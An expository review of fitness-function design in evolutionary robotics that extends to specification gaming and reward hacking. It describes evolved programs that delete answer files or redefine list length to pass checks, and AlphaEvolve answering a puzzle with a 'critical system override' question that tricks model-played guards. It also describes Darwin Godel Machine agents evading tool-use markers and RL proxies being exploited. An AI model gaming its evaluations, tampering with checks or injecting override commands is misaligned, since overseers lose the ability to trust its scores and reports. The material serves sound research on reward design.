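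The A-star score required the robot to be at a particular place at a particular moment, which makes it closer to scoring against a recorded drive than to measuring the remaining distance along the shortest open path. The distance measure would give credit for any position from which the rest of the journey is short, so these results don't count against it. Prabhu and colleagues also call their results inconclusive, and the evolving bodies make it harder to isolate the effect of the score.

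### Judging controllers by one another's scores

If researchers score each group of controllers only by the fitness function it evolved under, the scores are on different scales, and a high score may only show that the function was easy to satisfy. One remedy is cross-scoring, in which researchers also score each group by the other functions.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, and three groups of controllers evolve under a behavioural score for fast, clear driving, a tailored score for progress and clearance, and an aggregate score for the share of trials in which the robot arrives. Invented results might look like this:

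| Evolved under | Judged by behavioural score | Judged by tailored score | Judged by aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Tailored | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Aggregate | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. In the last column, the tailored group reaches the goal more often than the group that evolved for reaching it, so partial credit helped the search. The behavioural group drives well but seldom reaches the goal, so evolution optimised the designer's strategy at the expense of the task. If the aggregate group had scored 0.90 in its own column and 0.30 in the first, it would have found a way to reach the goal that the behavioural score would have selected against.

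In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) used cross-scoring to compare four of the survey's seven classes. They used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a neural network's layout and weights, to evolve simulated robots for several tasks, including avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal. They also measured how quickly evolution converged and how well the best controllers could adapt. They concluded that more prior knowledge can make a task simpler, and that researchers should pay more attention to the class of fitness function when comparing studies.

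We can't tell from cross-scoring which score represents the task. If Wales and colleagues had judged the robots by their area score, robots that wove down the passages might have beaten robots that completed the labyrinth. Researchers still need a test of success that is independent of the competing scores, and counting completed paths was a good choice in that respect.

### Knowledge in the starting position and the surroundings

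Nelson and Grant varied the environment instead of the formula. In their maze game for competing teams, some populations evolved in a series of increasingly difficult environments and others in a single one. According to Nelson and colleagues, neither group had a clear advantage, and the result was again not truly statistically significant. The game already had a fallback score for populations that could not win, so if both groups used it, there was little left to gain from increasing the difficulty in stages.

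*On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares generalists, robots that learn a whole foraging task, with pairs of specialists, in which one robot drops the objects and the other collects them. The generalists evolved under an aggregate score that gave no credit for getting closer to the objects, and they needed 30 generations before they consistently scored above zero. The specialists scored early, but they had narrower scores and also started close to the objects, where even driving in circles could earn points. Their early lead therefore does not show how much the narrower scores contributed.

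The researchers then tested both kinds of team on the same foraging task, with two robots in each team. This is the right way to compare them, because a specialist's high score on its own sub-task is weak evidence of how much its team collects.

### Other recent comparisons

*Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (2025) describes simulated rovers evolved with NEAT to look for survivors. In one scenario, the researchers removed the reward for exploring new ground to see whether the rovers could manage without it. They found that a moderate exploration reward and a high reward for finding a survivor worked best. The size of the reward mattered as well as its presence, and a ranking by class does not capture size.

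*Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (2026) also varies the reward given to robots learning to walk in a set direction. It compares controllers built from rhythmic oscillators with ordinary neural networks, and an evolutionary algorithm with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The choice of reward affected the performance and efficiency of both types of controller.

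Reinforcement learning offers related comparisons, though its learners can use a reward at every step. *SLOPE* (2026) reports that its method did significantly better when people divided a task into stages and rewarded each one than when it was rewarded only for success. General bonuses for exploration, including one based on entropy, worked reasonably well on simple tasks but much less well on complex ones, where rewards based on knowledge of what counts as progress helped more.

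The order of the rewards can matter too. Nelson and colleagues suggest beginning with a tailored score and switching to an aggregate one. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) instead starts with rewards for success alone and adds more frequent guidance later. In a cross-shaped maze, agents trained in this order reached their goals in fewer steps than agents trained with the other reward schemes. They must have succeeded often enough at first to learn something, so a population in which every controller scores zero could not begin this way.

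### Why the verdicts differ

| Comparison | How the researchers judged the controllers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wales and colleagues | Completing familiar and unfamiliar labyrinths after a fixed budget | Middle level best, with varied training |
| Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and others | Quality of the final controllers | Least knowledge best |
| Doitsidis and colleagues | Closeness, time, clearance and speed | Tailored and aggregate almost equal |
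| Prabhu and colleagues | Reaching the goal | Simple distance more reliable than a planned route |
| Divband Soorati and Hamann | Convergence, adaptation and cross-scoring | More knowledge can simplify the task |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because they depend on what was measured and when. Suppose a population evolved with a detailed score reaches 60% success within 50 generations and stays there. With an aggregate score, it has no success for 100 generations, then reaches 40% after 300 and 90% after 1,000. A researcher who measures the speed of convergence or stops at 300 generations will favour the detailed score, while one who compares success after 1,000 generations will favour the aggregate score.

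The studies also tend to treat prior knowledge as an amount, but much of its effect depends on whether it is correct and whether the robot can use it. Wales and colleagues improved their results by dropping the assumption that a robot should stay centred, and their area score did badly because of how it measured coverage. In the A-star experiment, the planned route was good, but the evolving robots could not follow it.

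The conclusions may also partly reflect how much work went into fixing each score. Wales and colleagues revised their sensor score several times as loopholes appeared. The known loophole in the area score remained, although larger squares or a different measure of progress might have closed it.

Luck is also hard to rule out, because four evolutions per condition can show only very large effects. Suppose three of four runs succeed under one score and one of four under another. A split at least that uneven would arise nearly half the time even if the two scores were equally good. Testing each controller twelve times does not help much, because repeated drives measure only how good that controller is, and another evolution might produce a quite different one. Researchers would need about 40 runs per score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 80%.

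### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would hold conditions such as the sensors and the genetic encoding constant, as Floreano and Urzelai already ask. It would also use the same starting positions and rules for ending a trial for every score, and allow each score the same number of trials and attempts to improve its formula. Before evolution began, the researchers would choose a test of success that none of the scores measured directly, such as completing unfamiliar labyrinths.

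Each score should contain everything in the previous one plus one more belief. The first could reward only completed laps, the second could add credit for progress along the passage, the third could add speed and straightness, and the fourth could add centring. The researchers could then rank the scores by how much knowledge they contain without having to compare unrelated formulas. Testing the same series in several labyrinths would show whether a belief helps everywhere or only where it is true. The researchers would also have to vary the weights at each step, because a useful term can do harm if its weight is too high.

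At least one task should be so hard that random controllers almost never succeed, because aggregate scores are most likely to fail there. Another task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, should have a well-known best solution. On that task, a new strategy can't beat the known one, so any shortfall under the aggregate score would come from leaving out the designer's knowledge. The researchers should test the controllers throughout evolution to see whether the ranking changes as the budget grows.

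## Recorded cases of evolution gaming its score

Wales, Wells and Meeden did not describe the loopholes that evolution found in their sensor score. Such omissions are common in the field. Researchers usually fix the fault, repeat the experiment and publish the final result, so the stories spread mainly by word of mouth. To record some of them, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for accounts on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

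The collection doesn't show how often evolution games its score, because nobody counted the experiments in which it produced what the designer wanted, and the editors were looking for the best stories. Some of the 32 stories are about legitimate solutions that surprised people rather than gaming. Lehman and colleagues believe that evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended, but this is an impression.

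What the cases can show is where the fault lay:

- **The score.** The rule rewards something the designer does not want, even when the computer applies it correctly.
- **The simulator.** The rule is reasonable, but the simulated world allows things that could not happen in a real one.
- **The measuring code.** The program that computes the score gets it wrong.

Putting more prior knowledge into the score helps only with the first of these.

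| Case | Wanted | Measured | Evolved | Kind of function | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | Walking or crawling | Average ground speed | Tall bodies that fell over | Aggregate | Score |
| Krcah's jumpers | High jumps | Height reached by one block | Poles that somersaulted | Aggregate | Score |
| Sorting program | A working sort | Tests passed | A program that returned nothing | Closest to tailored | Score |
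| Aircraft brakes | A fast, gentle stop | Stress on aircraft and pilot, among other things | Enormous braking force | Probably tailored | Simulator |
| Program with stored answers | Correct output | Match with the answers | A program that deleted the answers | Training data | Measuring code |
| Ofria's organisms | No gain in copying speed | Copying speed in a separate test | Organisms that stopped copying during the test | A filter, not a fitness function | Measuring procedure |

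### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, building each creature from connected blocks. A trial lasted ten simulated seconds. The early populations grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some creatures somersaulted to get further.

A rough calculation shows why this strategy scored well. If the computer tracks the centre of the body, a rigid pole 10 metres tall that topples without slipping moves its centre 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over a 10-second trial. That is faster than a creature that crawls at 0.3 metres per second. A 12-metre pole scores 0.6, so every increase in height raises the score, whereas crawling scores little until several joints work together.

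A longer trial would have lowered the score from falling. Over 100 seconds, the 10-metre pole averages 0.05 metres per second, while the crawler still averages 0.3. But each trial would take ten times as much computing, and a 60-metre pole would still score as high as the crawler. Sims instead gave each creature time to settle before measuring its movement.

### The settling period, step by step

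MacInnes and Di Paolo used the same remedy in 2004, when they evolved robots made of LEGO and servo motors. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the score was the distance travelled, measured only after a settling period. The repair works like this:

1. The simulator places the robot in its starting pose.
2. The simulation runs for a while, but movement earns nothing. A top-heavy robot falls over now.
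3. The computer records where the robot has come to rest.
4. The scored part of the trial begins, and the robot moves as far as it can.
5. The score is the distance between the resting place and the final position.

The 10-metre pole now scores zero because it finishes falling before step 3. MacInnes and Di Paolo's robots needed about 2,000 generations to evolve locomotion. Once built, the best one moved about 14 cm per minute and covered roughly half the distance its simulated version did in the same number of control steps.

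Nelson and colleagues say that the settling period makes the function "technically tailored, to a small degree". The formula still measures only distance, and they class the same formula as aggregate in other experiments. The extra knowledge is in the timing, which is based on the assumptions that falling is not locomotion and that any fall will be over when scoring starts.

The second belief can be wrong, because a pole with a broad enough foot could stand through the settling period and then kick itself over. The patch may also disadvantage legitimate designs. If the motors are off while the robot settles, a long-legged robot may collapse and have to get up before it can walk, so selection would tend to favour low bodies.

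Ignoring the start of a trial can also allow unexpected solutions. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for a simulated six-legged robot's fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but evolution produced one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Its feet may have touched the ground before the flip, but the computer ignored the first few tenths of a second of the trial. The editors count this as a legitimate solution, and it could be useful to a robot with damaged legs.

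### A patched score for jumping

Krcah wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, and at first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. A few produced tall towers that never moved, because an evenly built tower 1 metre tall scores 50 cm standing still.

Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. A motionless tower now earned almost nothing, but some creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up. A creature with a 70 cm pole can raise the foot by about 70 cm this way without really jumping.

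The patch relied on the belief that the lowest block at the start would stay the lowest. A stricter score could measure the height of the body's lowest point at each moment and reward the maximum. The tower would score zero, and the pole would earn credit only while it was entirely in the air. But most random creatures would probably never leave the ground, so the bootstrap problem could return. The designer would then have to give partial credit for something short of a jump, which would introduce another belief about how jumping develops.

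Even this stricter score would have failed in Sims's simulator. When Sims evolved jumping, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air, so they would have counted as jumping by any measure of height.

### Faults in the simulator

Sims's swimming creatures benefited from a different fault. The simulator advanced in small time steps and used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a simulated spring without friction, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

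1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 10% over 1,000 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows about 21,000-fold. The simulation was therefore accurate enough for ordinary movement, but creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy from nowhere and shot through the water.

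Cheney and others had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the bottom cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed these cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots moved across the ground by vibrating. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, changed how the simulator calculated the time step, and set a minimum body size, which also rules out any small robot that could have moved without the fault.

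A designer could have penalised vibration in the score instead, but only after noticing the trick. Other movements could still have used the free energy.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs were braking so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop.

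The score was already based on the correct assumption that strong forces are bad for the aircraft and the pilot. A heavier penalty on force would have changed nothing, because the recorded force was zero.

Evolving on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the result can still depend on incidental details of the set-up. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. It did so perfectly, but only at the temperatures in the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The circuit did the task, so evolution fitted it to the training conditions rather than gaming the score.

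### Passing the tests without a repair

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, it had to repair a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that were out of order.

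The tests did exactly what their authors had written them to do, so the fault was in the score. Closing the gap takes several patches:

1. Require as many numbers in the output as in the input. A program that returns a row of zeros passes.
2. Also require every number in the output to occur in the input. A program that repeats the smallest number passes.
3. Require every number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Now the output must be correctly sorted.

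Even then, a program could pass by storing the answers to the test inputs, unless the designer keeps changing those inputs. Sorting is also an unusually easy case because a short list of conditions defines it completely, which is not true of walking.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. This is a training-data function, the class with the most prior knowledge. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but inspection showed they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring code gave a perfect score when there was nothing to compare, so the other candidates got perfect scores too. More detailed answers would not have helped, because the candidate could have deleted those too. The fix was either to store the files where candidates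 could not delete them or to count a missing file as a failure.

Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, wanted to prevent mutations that let organisms copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received them.

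Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from them in the main population. The patch that finally worked replaced the separate test with a system that tracked copying speed along each line of descent and eliminated any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

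### Programs that a language model rewrites

The same problems occur in newer systems that evolve computer code. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and a user-supplied evaluation function scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs exploited weaknesses in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

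One task given to AlphaEvolve was to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, describes the first attempt in a 2025 post, *math discovery at scale*. The checking code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot, so the code counted slightly different distances as equal.

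To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. A shortest side of 0.1 multiplies the error by 100, and one of 0.001 multiplies it by a million, so crowding the points together no longer improved the score. But the change also steers the search away from near-solutions that happen to have a very short side. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three other vertices at the same distance from it, but none with four.

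Researchers closed another loophole without adding such a belief about the solution. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the movement as a series of positions, so a sofa could have cut through a wall between two of them. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This measure may underestimate a sofa's size but never overestimates it. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the optimal sofa. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

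Making the measurement stricter is therefore different from adding terms to the score. The exact arithmetic and worst-case bounds that Tao recommends reduce false successes without specifying what a good answer looks like, but they take considerable human effort to design.

### Tricking the simulated guards

Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards, one always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes/no questions and then opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

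AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The language model inside AlphaEvolve then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". AlphaEvolve earned the full $110 with a question that began by announcing a critical system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

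The score rewarded the right outcome, but the honest solution earned less than the trick because the simulated guards did not reliably follow their own rules. The trick also arose differently from those in the older cases. A language model wrote it down as a plan before testing it, whereas Sims's creatures became taller through random changes that happened to score well.

In a related experiment, programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions and could pay to question a language model that knew the answer. The researchers had told the model never to reveal the function, but some questions led it to repeat the formula, and the best programs became faster at getting it to do so. Restricting the replies to "yes" or "no" stopped this, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, so the programs were still less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

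### What users found in 2026

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but do not count the cases. In one of them, a program created a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but this trick does not require it to. In Python, an object can define its own length, so an evaluation function that gets the length from the returned object relies on the candidate's own code. Copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them there would prevent this.

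The mathematicians usually caught such tricks by looking at score charts and pictures of the objects the programs constructed, rather than by reading the programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. They often began with short runs before starting one that lasted days. Before each run, a language model also checked the set-up for known kinds of reward hack. It caught common ones, but new ones still appeared during evolution.

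The score sometimes needed work beyond closing loopholes. One user wanted to cut all the edges of a mathematical object with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional counterpart of flat planes) as possible, but the score gave too little guidance. The user suggested partial scores, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge. Designers of tailored fitness functions for robots have to weigh partial credit in the same way.

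### Hiding the check and limiting the edits

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents that modify their own code. One experiment tried to stop agents from pretending to use software tools. The system inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. An agent lost credit if the markers appeared in text that the language model itself had written, because this meant the model was imitating tool use.

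One agent scored highly without solving the problem, which was that the model made up tool use. The strategies tried during evolution included deleting the false tool use from the output, and one code change replaced the text markers with a different format. Changes like these can leave the check with nothing to detect even if the model still makes up tool use. Another agent reached a score of 1.67 through genuine improvement.

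The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that the agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible. Evolution by random mutation differs because it cannot read the code and can find its flaws only by chance. Hiding the code does not remove the flaws, though, and the high-scoring agent shows that gaming can still occur.

Another precaution is to limit what the language model may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to speed up computer systems, reports that gaming became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. It recommends removing code that does not need to evolve. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that tested about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's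 internal activity. That project also ran into unintentional reward hacking, and the paper warns that building a suitable environment takes a lot of work.

Restricting edits protects the measuring code without changing the score, but it also adds prior knowledge, because the designer has to decide in advance which parts of the program a good solution might need to change.

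## Misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning

Evolution judges a controller by one score for a whole trial. A reinforcement learner receives a number after every action, the reward, and adjusts its controller to collect as much of it as possible. The total over a trial is the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, match up the terms of the two fields. Fitness corresponds to the return, often averaged over several trials, and evolutionary algorithms have no counterpart to the single reward. Floreano and Mondada's corridor score could serve as a reward almost unchanged, because their computer already calculated it at every action.

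Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, and this can change which behaviour they favour. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 for reaching a goal 500 steps away is worth about 0.66 at the start, less than a reward of 1 on the next step. An evolutionary algorithm that added up the same rewards without discounting would favour the goal. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning that designers usually don't want in the score for a task with a definite end.

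Reinforcement learning has the same main problem as evolutionary search. Both optimize a score that someone specified, so both favor a strategy that scores high without doing the task, if the search finds it.

### The boat that never finished the race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, but they earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with the game's score as its reward, which researchers assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

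*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the boat as a case of badly designed shaping, meaning extra reward on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe only in the form that Ng, Harada and Russell identified. OpenAI's account suggests a slightly different mistake. The researchers assumed that an existing score measured the outcome, and nobody had checked whether finishing the race was the best way to earn it. They didn't add the targets to help the boat learn, as they would have in shaping.

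Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, which they blame on how the task was specified rather than on the learning algorithm. In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions. Krcah's jumping creatures exploited the same weakness, because their score also tracked the height of one part of the body.

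Systems can also game a reward because of mistaken human feedback or faults in the simulator. Another cause, which matters more outside a simulator, is reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward signal itself or the preferences of the people it serves.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification becomes more important as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A weak algorithm, for example, might never have discovered the lagoon.

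### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this argument. They took four simulated environments, wrote a "true" reward for each, and trained controllers on nine flawed proxies. The environments were road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies into three types:

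- **Wrong weights.** The proxy measures the right things but gives one too little or too much importance, for example by underpenalising lane changes.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right quantity in only part of the relevant space or time, such as speed near a junction instead of on all roads.

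| Type | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the clearest case, the learner controlled some of the cars on a motorway with a slip road, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road and never merged.

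In an invented example, 20 cars on a motorway drive at 20 metres per second, but slow to 18 if another car merges at 15. The average speed of all 21 cars is 17.9 metres per second if the car merges and 19.0 if it stops, so stopping gives a higher reward when the reward is average speed. But over a kilometre, the average journey takes 56 seconds if the car merges and 76 seconds if it stops for ten minutes, and the average keeps rising the longer the car waits.

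Pan and colleagues varied the networks' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size while the proxy reward jumped. They call these drops phase transitions. Testing only networks below that size would have given a designer little warning.

Longer training and finer control over actions, like larger size, can make a learner more capable. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

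Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward. In a second version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies themselves, so the five failures out of nine don't measure how often rewards go wrong in practice.

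A designer can't rule out the problem by checking that proxy and true reward rise and fall together. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated, even for controllers that had already learned to exploit the difference. They also tried to detect bad controllers by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted controller. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

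### Which fitness functions have which fault

Pan and colleagues do not discuss the classes of fitness function used in evolutionary robotics, so matching their types to those classes is an interpretation.

A fitness function can have wrong weights only if it has at least two terms, so a count of objects at the nest avoids this problem. The risk is mainly in tailored functions and in behavioural functions that add their terms together. For example, Simões and Barone's score could penalise hitting a wall less than turning away early.

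The typical fault of behavioural functions is that they measure the wrong concept, scoring fast, straight driving instead of exploration. Aggregate functions can have this fault too. Wales and colleagues found that robots wove from side to side to cover more squares.

Aggregate functions seem most prone to wrong scope. Sims's ten-second trials, for example, were short enough that a creature could score well by falling over. Training-data functions have a similar limit, because they score a controller only in the situations someone recorded.

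If this reading is right, taking prior knowledge out of a score removes some opportunities for error and leaves others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, takes a compatible view, describing sparse rewards, which arrive only rarely, as harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. They can still be hacked, as when the sorting program that returned an empty list passed a test of the final result.

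### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so every controller carries one out. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

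Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at one point each. Take three policies and two possible proxies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy counts attic only | Proxy counts attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: clean everything | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks A above B even though B is better. The other proxy scores A and B equally but never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable on these three policies.

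The robot could also choose at random. Policy D follows A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. Its expected proxy reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and its expected true reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Policy B has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Going from B to D raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the second proxy is hackable once random policies are allowed.

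Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies with near-optimal returns does not change this. With a finite set of policies, a proxy that is unhackable, informative and different from the true reward always exists, but it may be hard to find.

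The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A learner that fully maximised the attic-and-bedroom proxy would end up with policy C, which is also the best for the owner. The reversal between B and D makes the proxy hackable, but it would matter only if training stopped at D. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which a learner is unlikely to come across. Calling a proxy hackable therefore means only that it could go wrong, which is true of nearly every proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the question by applying the definition to only two policies, an optimised one and a trusted reference.

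### Measuring hacking from a starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a reference, which they call the base policy. It might be typical human driving, or a language model before training on human preferences. Their definition has two parts:

1. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
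2. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first part excludes absurd cases, such as maximising the exact opposite of the true reward, which would do harm but is not a proxy for it. In the traffic simulator, speed is a reasonable proxy because human drivers rarely stop on a slip road indefinitely. The correlation breaks down once the learner behaves outside the range in which it held.

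This suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the learner for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is the correlation, χ² measures how far the mix of situations and actions has moved, and each gain is in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls below zero and guarantees no improvement.

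They compared the results in five environments. Higher numbers are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

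These results use the penalty strength that did best on the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

Which reward is the true one depends on whose interests count. In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true reward and cost as part of the flawed proxy. Pan and colleagues had earlier taken the position of a patient who can't afford the treatment, so they used cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy.

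The definition also fits evolution less well, because evolution usually starts with random controllers. If those are the base policy, Sims's falling creatures were not reward hacking, since the random creatures they evolved from couldn't walk either. They would count as reward hacking if the base policy were a competent walker.

### Too much of a learned reward

A reward learned from people's judgements is also a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises such a proxy increasingly hard. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller networks on the labels.

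The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the computer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the gold score rose, levelled off and then, with the weaker proxies, fell. The gold score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

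Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises d to 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 1.16, so the extra search makes the answer worse. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

The winner's curse explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. But if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score on average. Since the gold score falls instead, the proxy's errors must take some other form.

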